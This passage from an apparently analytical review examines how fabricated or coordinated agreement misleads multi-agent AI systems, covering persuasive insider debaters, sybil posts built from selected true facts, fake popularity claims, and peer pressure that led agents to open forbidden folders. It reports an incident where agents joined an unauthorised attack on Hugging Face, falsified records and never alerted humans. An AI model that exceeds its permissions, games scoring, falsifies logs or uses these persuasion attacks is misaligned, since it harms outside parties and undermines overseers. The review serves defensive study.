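*Results without a defence. Where two figures appear, the paper reports both for the same condition.*

The single liar did more harm than the pair, which is surprising if agents judge claims by how many speakers support them. But the single liar also planted about 24% more false claims than the pair did together, so the comparison can't show whether coordination helps an attacker. A fairer test would divide the same claims among different numbers of speakers. The size of the accuracy gap is also uncertain, because it is 12 points by one set of figures and 3 points by the other.

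The evidence that repetition makes false claims more persuasive is mixed. False claims made up a growing share of the discussion with either one or two liars, but between the first and second rounds the rate at which agents adopted them fell from 18.3% to 15.0% with one liar and from 11.7% to 8.6% with two. The claims seem to have accumulated without becoming more persuasive. Adoption rose only when the attacker corrupted the verifier, the component that checks claims, so that it favoured false ones. That attack also produced the lowest accuracy, 75.0%.

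How far a false claim spread depended heavily on which agents read each other's messages. It reached about two agents on average when each agent read only its neighbours in a ring, and nearly all six when a few well-connected agents passed messages to the rest. Jamshidi's defence reduces trust in unreliable agents, checks claims against outside evidence and isolates the least reliable agents. Under attack, it cut the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%, and checking claims was its most effective single part.

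### How much comes from the argument

The debates in *Persuasion from Within* provide the clearest evidence on the effect of argument. The untrained and fully trained insiders ran on the same model, and each was a single debater that had to promote a wrong answer. The honest agents' accuracy was almost 36 points lower against the trained insider, and the difference came entirely from what the insider wrote.

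Two earlier studies had examined debates with a persuasive adversary. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) found that an adversary could lower the accuracy of individual agents by up to 30%, and that persuasiveness was an important part of its power. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that even low-quality material retrieved from outside sources could make flawed arguments look more credible. *Persuasion from Within* reproduced the two attacks on its own panel, where they lowered accuracy by 11 and 12.5 points respectively. In both attacks, the adversary could choose the best of several arguments but was not trained on how this panel behaves.

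A single adviser can be enough to mislead a leader. In the engineering study, the leader calculated the pressure loss in a water pipe. Its only adviser insisted on a friction formula that used 25 instead of 64, which changes the answer from 0.32 to 0.125 pascals. The leader, running on GPT-4o mini, accepted the wrong formula every time when its instructions included no warning about misleading advice. With the warning, it rejected the formula 47% of the time. Leaders that had the same warning but no instruction to be concise rejected it up to 87% of the time. Wiesmeier and colleagues suggest that these leaders were more likely to solve the problem themselves first, which would fit the finding that reasoning reduces conformity. However, a leader that ignored all advice would also do well in this test, because the only adviser was always wrong.

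An honest agent can still mislead a panel if it is persuasive, since an agent that rarely changes its answer can seem to have good reasons for it. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three honest agents diagnose plant diseases from photographs. Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own diagnosis. Grok was among the least accurate of the three, but it changed its diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases.

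An attacker therefore doesn't need a fabricated majority to mislead a panel, but these studies don't show that numbers are unimportant, because most tested only one adversary. Ko and colleagues varied the number, but each new adversary also brought a new argument. The best evidence that numbers alone have an effect still comes from the quizzes with invented peers who give no reasons.

### Why more agents and more rounds did not reliably help

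Adding honest agents and running more rounds of debate have not been dependable defenses, though more honest agents should dilute an attacker's influence and more rounds should give the panel time to find its mistakes. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* found that both had a limited effect, and Kraidia and colleagues concluded that neither reliably protects a panel from a persuasive adversary. Cui and Du found that their mixed panel was less likely to reach the right answer after four rounds than after three.

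Xie and colleagues tested a different attack, in which one agent gradually changes the question the group is trying to answer. Accuracy on programming tasks fell from 56% to 31% as the group grew from three agents to six, and it also fell with each additional round. Every group contained the attacker, so some of the decline may have occurred because larger groups of GPT-4o mini agents write worse programs even without an attacker.

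A simple model shows how extra rounds can hurt. Suppose an honest agent with the right answer switches to the wrong one with probability $a$ in each round, and an agent with the wrong answer switches back with probability $b$. If $w_t$ is the share of honest agents who are wrong after round $t$, then

$$w_{t+1}=(1-b)\,w_t+a\,(1-w_t)$$

and this share approaches $a/(a+b)$ wherever it started. With $a=0.2$, $b=0.1$ and 30% of agents wrong at first, 41% are wrong after one round, 54% after three and eventually 67%. Extra rounds help only if the attacker is less persuasive than the truth. A trained insider improves its odds by raising $a$.

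A larger panel then makes the result worse, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each vote is wrong two thirds of the time, a majority of three independent voters is wrong 74% of the time, and a majority of eleven 88%. Real agents are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

The model assumes that $a$ stays the same as the panel grows. More honest agents might lower it, particularly for small models, which seem to side with the majority. But a compromised agent can easily invent more participants, and any honest agents it persuades will repeat its claim. In most debate designs, the compromised agent can also speak to every member in every round.

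Reducing the number of agents that hear the attacker may work better than adding members. In the line game in *Persuasion from Within*, the attack still worked with eight honest agents and with as many as 50 rounds, but it stopped working when the insider could communicate with only one honest agent. But with fewer links, honest corrections also have fewer ways to spread.

### How close these panels are to deployed ones

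The experiments used small groups, usually two to six agents, and mostly asked questions with known answers. Few of the agents could check a claim for themselves. *Persuasion from Within* leaves three common features of real systems for future work: tools, panels that mix different models, and judges. Many of the target models are also small or old. Current leading models would probably do better on the same questions, but not necessarily on the unfamiliar, ambiguous ones that a company would use a panel for.

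Coding tools with worker agents are probably the closest match among systems already in common use. They resemble Xie and colleagues' groups with a coordinator, which lost the least accuracy. A coding agent can also run the program and discover that a recommended library doesn't exist, but it would have a harder time detecting that a library which installs and works is malicious.

Some of the attacks require more access than a typical outsider has. The trained insider needs about 3,000 recorded debates, roughly as many live ones, and knowledge of the honest agents' instructions, although rewording those instructions barely weakened the attack. An employee or a supplier might have such access. On an open board, the records are public and practice takes only time.

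Cui and Du's attack depends on a weakness that is easier to fix. Their software pasted each agent's message into the others' prompts as plain text, so one agent could imitate several. The software could prevent this by accepting only one answer per member and adding the sender labels itself. These changes would not stop the trained insider, which is a real panel member and doesn't imitate other agents.

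## Coordinated messages on the open web, in markets and on agent networks

The builder of a closed panel can allow one answer per member and label it with its true sender, but nobody can do this for the open web. Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for settings where agents operate through public infrastructure with no central governing authority. In these settings, anyone can publish a page, a review or a post that an agent may later read, so an attacker doesn't need a place on a panel.

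### From a post to a decision

Suppose the attacker posts one false approval of the package on a public forum. The post has no effect until an agent retrieves it. The coding agent sends a query to a search tool, the tool ranks the matching posts, and the software around the agent copies some into the prompt. If the forum has 50 honest posts about the package and the agent reads ten posts at random, it sees the attacker's post about 20% of the time. If the attacker posts 15 approvals under 15 names, the agent sees at least one of them 94% of the time. Posting many times therefore helps the attacker even if the agent ignores how many accounts agree.

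On average, though, only 2.3 of the ten posts would be the attacker's. To dominate what the agent reads, the attacker also has to influence the ranking, perhaps with votes from its own accounts. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites evidence that page content can steer commercial search assistants. Specially written pages made the assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. The pages worked more often when their wording overlapped with the user's request. As such attacks multiplied, recommendation rates fell for all products.

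Once the approval is in the prompt, it can sway the agent's decision to install the package. If the agent then posts its own approval, honest herding can begin. News sites that copy each other's reports can multiply a claim in the same way.

### True posts that suggest a false conclusion

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, simulated this whole path using only true posts. In one example, the attacker wants readers to believe that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo. In fact, the gunmen had already killed journalists inside the building. The attacker posts that Merabet was patrolling nearby and was the first to confront the gunmen, but never that he died first. An agent that read the posts still concluded that he did, with a stated confidence of 0.92.

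The test material, CoPHEME, comes from an existing collection of Twitter rumours about real news events. It contains 4,950 posts from six events, labelled as true or as not rumours, and 1,090 rumours that could serve as the attacker's false conclusion. Three agents prepare the attack. One drafts a misleading account from true material, another splits it into posts and puts them in order, and the third judges how convincing the result is and rejects anything made up. Sybil identities then publish the posts in a feed alongside ordinary ones. For each rumour, five analyst agents each read the feed, state their own main conclusion and then say whether they believe the attacker's.

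On average, the attack succeeded 74.4% of the time against eight proprietary models and 70.6% of the time against six open-weight models. These 14 models came from four families, although the abstract describes them as 14 model families.

| Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3, 3.5 and 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 83.1%, 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini and full size | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
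| Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 71.6%, 79.2%, 76.8% |

*Results of Hu and colleagues, over all six events.*

In each proprietary series, the newer or larger models resisted better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant. Today's leading models might do better still, but the study doesn't include them.

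Hu and colleagues don't report how often analysts believed the same rumours after reading a feed without the attacker's posts, so these rates may include some agreement prompted by asking about a specific rumour. Such prompting probably doesn't explain most of the effect, because success on the Charlie Hebdo rumours fell from 77.0% to 26.8% when a single model did the work of the three attacking agents, although the analysts were still asked the question.

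The restriction to true posts also seems looser than it sounds. In the Sydney siege example, the false conclusion is that a café held 13 hostages, and the sequence of posts ends with 13 people "confirmed", which comes close to stating the false claim. Some target rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, so believing them wasn't always a mistake.

The study's main gap on manufactured consensus is that it never published the same posts under a single name, so it can't show whether the number of apparent authors mattered. Leaving out the agent that put the posts in order lowered success by only 7.3 points, so most of the effect probably came from which facts the attacker chose and how it worded them. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, success peaked at 11 to 15 posts and fell when there were more. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to contradictions and overload.

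Choosing among true facts can be very powerful when the attacker has many to choose from. Suppose only 1% of the 1,814 true posts about Charlie Hebdo happen to suggest some false conclusion. That still gives the attacker about 18 posts, and the attack on this event used about seven on average. An analyst that took seven such posts for a random sample would be looking at a coincidence with a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion, so it would naturally look for an explanation, and the false conclusion provides one. But if the attacker could have found seven suitable posts whether or not the conclusion was true, then

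$$\frac{P(\text{posts shown}\mid \text{conclusion true})}{P(\text{posts shown}\mid \text{conclusion false})}=1$$

and the posts are no evidence for the conclusion at all. They are worth as little as the guru's followers in Goldman's example. Checking each post for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Tracing the posts to their origins might not either, because each could come from a different real witness.

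### When analysts agree with each other

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a second stage would catch the error. In one version, the false conclusion was accepted if most of the five analysts believed it. In the other, a judge agent read the feed and the analysts' reports before deciding. The false conclusions were accepted more than 60% of the time, and the judge did only modestly better than the vote.

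The vote was unlikely to help. The five analysts ran on the same model and read the same feed, so their agreement had a common origin, and each was more likely to be wrong than right. Their reports would still look like five separate investigations to anyone who saw nothing else. The attacker obtained a false majority without controlling any of the analysts.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a judge gives more weight to the analysts' conclusions than to the raw posts. That is plausible, but the judge ran on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which had accepted 76.8% of the false conclusions as an analyst. Since the judge also read the feed, it may have made the same mistake without the analysts' reports. The study did not include a judge that saw only the feed for comparison.

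### Why reasoning helped in one test and hurt in another

The reasoning models in this study were more susceptible than ordinary models of the same size, by 12 points at 7 billion parameters and 5 points at 14 billion. Asking two models to reason step by step also raised attack success by 3.1 and 4.7 points. Soffer and colleagues, however, found that conformity fell by half when models explained their answer first.

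Part of this contradiction may be noise. The step-by-step test covered only the Charlie Hebdo rumours, and without the instruction, one of its two models scored 77.0% in that test but 74.9% on the same event in the main results. A rise of 3 to 5 points isn't much larger than that gap. The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models is stronger evidence, but it covers only small open models, which may also differ in other parts of their training.

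Both results could still be correct, because the models reasoned about different material. In Soffer and colleagues' test, a model could reason its way back to an answer it had already found alone. The analysts had to answer from a feed about a news event. Reasoning about the feed meant connecting its posts, which the attacker had chosen to lead to the false conclusion when connected.

Reasoning seems to make a model rely less on what others conclude and more on what the available material implies. This should help an agent that reads five approvals of a package with no supporting details. It could hurt an agent that reads five accurate but carefully selected details about the package, unless it also considers why it is seeing those details and not others. Neither study tested this directly, which would require giving the same model, with and without reasoning, both posts that state a false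 conclusion and posts that only imply it.

### Popularity claims in markets

Shopping agents are an obvious target because sellers already write much of what they read. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which assistant agents bought from restaurants and contractors run by other agents. One business could add false material to its description, such as invented reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers. The researchers measured average payments to that business on a scale up to 3.

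GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept these payments below 1, and Sonnet 4.5 reacted to almost none of the manipulations. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Fake popularity and credentials increased payments from the two open models in particular, while prompt injection often redirected all of the vulnerable models' payments to the attacker. Yet a seller might gain more just by replying quickly, because every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time.

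Buecheler and colleagues measured popularity claims more precisely in October 2026. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one of them and then raised that product's price. If $S(g)$ is how often the model recommends the product when it costs a fraction $g$ more than the other, the value of the sentence is

$$\text{PE}=\inf\{g : S(g)\le \tfrac12\}$$

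This is the smallest price premium at which the model no longer picks the product more than half the time. For GPT-4o, a claim of over 10,000 customers offset a premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
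| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |

*Premium that each claim offsets for headphones, from the results of Buecheler and colleagues. Jev returns the probability of each choice instead of text.*

The comparison between these four models is fairly safe because all of them almost always reject the more expensive of two identical products when the price gap is 10%. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive one 44% of the time. It still chose products with the two strongest claims at more than double the price, but this reflects its indifference to price as much as the effect of the claims.

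The audit covers 113,472 trials, but each condition uses only six pairs of products, so the exact percentages are less certain than the trial count suggests. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim practically every time, but it did the same for a product with one extra neutral sentence, even though that sentence was worth only 2.0% in the price test. An attack success rate measured between two equal options can therefore make a very weak influence look overwhelming.

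Claims of larger crowds had more effect in this experiment, whereas going from five to ten invented participants made almost no difference in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's quiz. The larger numbers may not explain the effect, because the stronger claims also added words such as "best-selling". Responding to these claims isn't necessarily a mistake, since a product that 100,000 people chose may well be better, and the experiment treated every claim as true. But a dishonest seller can just as easily make the same claim, and these models had no way to check it.

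The two market studies' results may differ because their agents faced different choices. In Buecheler and colleagues' study, the products were otherwise identical, so the popularity claim was the only reason to prefer one. Agents in Magentic Marketplace could compare prices and had to find a business that met all of the customer's requirements. Popularity claims, like the crowd in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's quiz, may mainly sway choices between acceptable options.

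In both studies, one seller reported a crowd in its own listing. Many reviews from apparently separate buyers would more closely resemble the package board, and could be more convincing because no single interested party makes the claim. Platforms may have mixed motives for preventing this. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that a platform that knows its visiting agents trust one another's recommendations could display agent-written reviews to increase sales, but could also use that knowledge to ban misleading tactics.

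### What the Moltbook figures show

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that the number of accounts can be a poor guide to the number of parties behind them. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found the site's database open to anyone on the internet. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how fast one person could register agents, and it did not check whether an agent was an AI. Until the site fixed the problem on 1 February, outsiders could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have made honest agents appear to agree without creating any new accounts.

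The ratio of 88 to 1 doesn't show why owners registered so many agents. An owner might have registered hundreds as an experiment, to inflate the site's numbers or to run a scam. Because the ratio is an average, it also doesn't show whether most owners had many agents or a few owners had nearly all of them. Many of the agents may never have posted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) analysed two weeks of activity and found posts or comments from 55,932 agents, fewer than 4% of the advertised number.

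Records of what the accounts did are more informative. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, coordinating their timing to within a second. Their share dropped to 0.5% after the platform intervened. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports one post that appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, with an average score of 1.3. It was an automated command to create units of a cryptocurrency token, so heavy coordination is not always an attempt to persuade.

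Li also used timing to estimate how often people were directing the agents. Most agents on the site ran on software that activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person was prompting them. Among accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% were irregular and 15.3% regular. Timing, too, can't distinguish someone building a false majority from someone playing with new software.

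The way agents found each other on Moltbook could still help an attacker. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed, which favours whoever posts most often. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that 98.33% of the coordinated episodes it detected lasted less than a day, which is still long enough to reach agents that check the site every few hours. These figures don't show that a coordinated campaign changed any agent's decision, but they do mean that a reader on a forum like this one should consider it very likely that one party wrote all five approvals. Identity credentials could make this less likely if they made each extra account hard to obtain.

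### AI swarms aimed at people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) is about messages read by people rather than by agents. The researchers expect that one party will be able to run thousands of AI personas that enter online communities, adapt to replies and create the impression that most people hold some view, which they call synthetic consensus. These personas would be harder to detect than older bot networks, which repeated one script, because they would differ in style and posting times.

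The paper is a warning and a set of policy proposals, and its evidence on past campaigns is mixed. The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and Badji wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

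Schroeder and colleagues warn that people who mistake one operator's personas for separate citizens will give too much weight to their agreement. The warning applies to AI agents with little change. Varied wording would also defeat a filter that looks for copies, whether the reader is a person or an agent.

Swarms may be able to refine their messages more easily against agents than against people. The authors expect swarms to run many small experiments and keep the messages that work best, which requires audience reactions they can measure. Against an agent, an attacker could practise privately on the same model or an imitation of it, as the trained insider did in *Persuasion from Within*.

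Other harms depend on human psychology. Harassment can drive a politician out of public life, and fear of fake accounts can make people withdraw into private groups, but neither has an obvious equivalent for a coding agent. Pressure from perceived social norms is less clear, since some models conformed more when the prompt described an audience. Shifting a community's views over months would also work differently on an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier visits. The attacker would have to change something that lasts, such as the agent's stored notes or the forum's archive.

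Coordinated messages have the longest-lasting effect when they enter training data. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could fill the web with invented discussions that developers later use to train new models. They don't measure this effect, but if it occurred, an agent could favour the false majority's answer before reading any posts. Asking the agent to answer before it reads the posts would then offer no protection, because its own answer would already reflect the attack.

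## False agreement about what is permitted

A false majority can also change what an agent treats as allowed. Suppose the company that runs the coding agent lets it install only packages that the security team has reviewed, and the package the agent needs is still waiting for review. Five posts on the board describe other agents installing it anyway, but none contains a claim that the package is safe or that the rule is wrong.

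Source independence matters much less here than it does when agents report that a package works, where five independent tests are good evidence. Only the company can lift its own rule, so five independent violations don't permit another. At most, the posts are evidence that the company has lifted the rule or doesn't enforce it, and the agent could check that by asking. An honest majority is about as dangerous as a fabricated one, because tracing each post to a real installation would only confirm that five agents broke the rule.

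### A forbidden folder and ten scripted teammates

In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (October 2026), Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment on this kind of agreement. An agent running on an unnamed leading model worked in a finance team. Its instructions barred it from one data folder, but the report it had to complete required a file from that folder. To follow the rule, it had to say it was stuck and ask for help.

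Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten scripted teammates. A run counted as a violation if the agent opened the folder. Check Point tuned the scenario, aiming for a violation rate of about 50%, so that the agent started with no strong tendency either way. Each condition was repeated hundreds of times.

In some conditions, teammates argued for breaking the rule. In others, they posted that they agreed with the rule and would stay out of the folder, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file, without giving reasons or asking the agent to do the same.

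| What the teammates did | Violations | Baseline in the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that a brief look cost less than three blocked tickets | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One reversed | 48% | 33% |
| Four reversed | 74% | 44% |
| Eight reversed | 98% | 44% |

All three arguments made the agent more obedient to the rule. When one teammate called its choice the inferior one, it replied that the rule was "categorical". The opposite happened in Ko and colleagues' quizzes, where longer arguments made adversaries more effective.

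Four reversals raised the violation rate by 30 points, and four more raised it by another 24, whereas in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's word quiz the effect hardly grew beyond five participants. After eight reversals, the two teammates who hadn't reversed apparently gave the agent little protection, although a single ally was enough to help Asch's subjects.

Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information, while arguing for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as pressure. That is plausible, but the design doesn't isolate the effect of the reversal. The teammates who insisted that the restriction had been lifted also claimed that several of them had already read the file, and violations still fell to 11%. Either the urging cancelled the effect of their example, or an example only works when the peers have first endorsed the rule. To find out which, Check Point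 would need a condition in which teammates report opening the folder but neither endorse the rule beforehand nor urge anyone else to open it.

In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never cited a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation about 90% of the time, and otherwise it referred to an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. Laurmaa doesn't explain how that message fitted into these runs. If it was on the board throughout, the reversals may have worked partly by making the message believable. The agent would then have wrongly concluded that the rule no longer applied.

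In a follow-up, posts from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. An attacker might therefore need to supply only the first few reversals and could leave the rest to honest agents. The later violations would then provide almost no evidence that the company had lifted the rule. An agent that has seen eight reversals opens the folder 98% of the time while the rule is still in force. Even if it would always open the folder once the rule was lifted, seeing it open the folder multiplies the odds that the rule has been lifted by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

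The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. Check Point sells a product that blocks actions like this one, and the article ends by promoting it. Other researchers can't repeat the test because they don't know which model it used, and the test covers only one rule in one scenario. The baseline also differed by 11 points between the two series. Laurmaa attributes this to the agent's randomness, but the gap is rather large for conditions with hundreds of runs.

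An undecided agent is also the easiest to sway. Eight reversals multiplied the odds of a violation by about 62. If they had the same effect on the odds for an agent that normally breaks a rule 1% of the time, it would break the rule about 39% of the time. The effect could be much smaller for a rule that the agent holds firmly, but this experiment didn't test such a rule.

### Peer example without an attacker

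Laurmaa starts from an incident in which nobody scripted the peers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised board. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed these actions.

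Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, and that agents often recognised it as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This line comes from the agent's private reasoning, not from a message to other agents as Laurmaa presents it, so no other agent would have counted it as agreement.

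Some agents acted as if the group could give permission. One hesitated because its task didn't cover the action it was considering. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. In a different case, an agent asked the board to approve or veto an email to a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when it received a veto. Posts on the board could restrain agents as well as encourage them, but the board had no authority to do either. Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

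The "GO" succeeded where Check Point's arguments had failed, perhaps because the agent was already inclined to proceed and was only waiting for approval. Other agents did not copy the agents around them. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

### Why citing peers doesn't prove they were the cause

An agent that cites its peers may have acted for other reasons. The agent that wrote "peers doing it" also cited the impossible task, and either reason could have been enough. Check Point's agent never cited a teammate even though the reversals clearly changed its behaviour, so the absence of a citation doesn't show that peers had no influence.

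Most of the motives that other agents expressed had little to do with what was permitted. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program they thought would score their work, 25 had been assigned to the attack by another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The classification had no category for agents that thought the others' conduct made the attack acceptable. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

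Several other causes could have made the agents act alike:

- They had similar problems. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group.
- About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same internal research model. Their choices were far from 700 separate judgements, and many might have made the same choice alone.
- That model's training had sometimes rewarded cheating and improvised communication between agents.
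- Posts on the board contained useful discoveries as well as examples. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent reported a breakthrough, so some agents may have joined because the attack had started to look promising.

OpenAI's technical report says that messages between agents caused some agents to deviate from their goals. It also lists impossible tasks and the agents' persistence as causes, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

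Even a controlled experiment can't show which individual violations the peers caused. Check Point's agent broke the rule 44% of the time without any reversals and 74% of the time after four. If reversals never made an agent more obedient, they caused (74 − 44)/74, or about 41%, of the violations in the runs with four reversals. The other 59% would have happened anyway, and we can't tell from a single run which kind of violation it was. The OpenAI incident has no equivalent baseline, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with an empty board.

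### Permissions outside the model

The most direct defence, which Laurmaa recommends, is to take the decision away from the agent. When the agent requests the file, software outside the model checks the request against a list of permissions and refuses it, whatever the agent has read or concluded. Eight reversals might still lead the agent to try the folder 98% of the time, but it wouldn't get in unless it found a way around the control. The equivalent for the package board is an installer that accepts only reviewed packages.

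Such a control also resolves honest doubt about whether a rule still applies. If the company lifts the restriction, it changes the list and the agent's next request succeeds, so the agent never has to infer the rule from what its peers are doing.

Some rules are hard to turn into permissions. Software can block a folder, but it can't easily enforce an instruction to email customers only when there is a good reason. Controls can also have holes, and the agents in the July incident found several. OpenAI's technical report concludes that no single control should be assumed fully robust. It recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires and protecting anything important with several independent controls. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone won't be enough as agents become more capable.

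An agent with an acceptable way to stop also has less reason to look for ways around the rules. Check Point's agent and many of OpenAI's had tasks they couldn't finish within the rules. OpenAI now says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions. That may not be enough for this attack, because Check Point's reversals contained no instructions. Another part of the training matches the attack more closely, because it teaches models to stay within their permissions even after meeting "persuasive peers".

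### Logs of what each agent read

An agent's own record of a violation can leave out what led to it. In Check Point's runs, the record would usually show an agent opening a forbidden folder for no stated reason. Laurmaa therefore recommends recording which messages each agent received before it acted, and in what order.

An investigator who still has access to the model could use a log like this to restore the agent's context from just before the violation and run it many times, with and without the peers' messages. The log alone shows only that the agent saw its peers break a rule, and these runs would supply the missing comparison. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

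Their investigation also shows how hard it can be to reconstruct events afterwards. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, mostly as small tests, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them. There was also far too much for three people to read, so they spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI agents to help them, and those agents made mistakes too.

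An operator can also use logs to expose a fabricated majority. Check Point's scripted teammates claimed to have opened a folder they never touched. If eight agents report opening a file and the file system shows no access, the reports are false, and the operator should find out who wrote them. This check requires seeing both the messages and the actions, so a company can do it for its own agents but a visitor to a public board can't.

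### Alerts when several agents abandon a rule

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to a group. An agent that passes every test alone may still break a rule after watching its teammates break it, and a monitor that judges one agent at a time could dismiss each violation as an isolated lapse.

Laurmaa proposes a review whenever several agents abandon the same restriction within a short period. Suppose ten agents each have a 2% chance of breaking a rule in any given hour. If they act independently, three or more will break it in the same hour less than once in a thousand hours. An alert triggered by three violations in an hour would rarely be due to chance. It could still have an innocent cause, such as a missing file that leaves every agent stuck, but an operator would want to know about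 that too.

The alert should cover posts as well as actions. If it counts only real violations, an attacker can post eight false reversals without triggering it, and the first real violation will be the target's. If it counts reported violations too, a reviewer could step in before the target acts.

Someone also has to act on the alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at OpenAI. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

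## Counting independent origins instead of messages

A fabricated majority would lose most of its influence on an agent that counted independent origins instead of messages. Some current models can count this way when the prompt identifies which reports share a source. The evidence is less encouraging when models have to notice the copies themselves, though it comes mostly from older models.

### How models treat copies

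*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models' only information about these people came from news reports in the prompt, and without a report they accepted at most 1% of the claims. Except where noted in the table, each copy of a report appeared under the name of a different invented outlet.

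| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies, one outlet | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they are reprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

*Share of false claims accepted, from the results of Metales and colleagues.*

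Llama and phi4 treated copies as confirmation. Llama seems to have counted outlets, since it accepted claims no more often after three copies from one outlet than after a single report. This offers little protection because an attacker can invent outlet names as easily as posts. Both models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three (44% for Llama and 50% for phi4), although part of phi4's drop came from answers that were cut off before they gave a verdict.

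Telling the models about the copying affected them very differently. A note describing the reports as reprints of one wire story had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims after a single report with no note. With the note, it rejected all of them, but it also rejected true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the story rather than a reason to count the three reports as one. A false note that the copies were independent had no significant effect on any of the four models, so an attacker would gain little by adding one.

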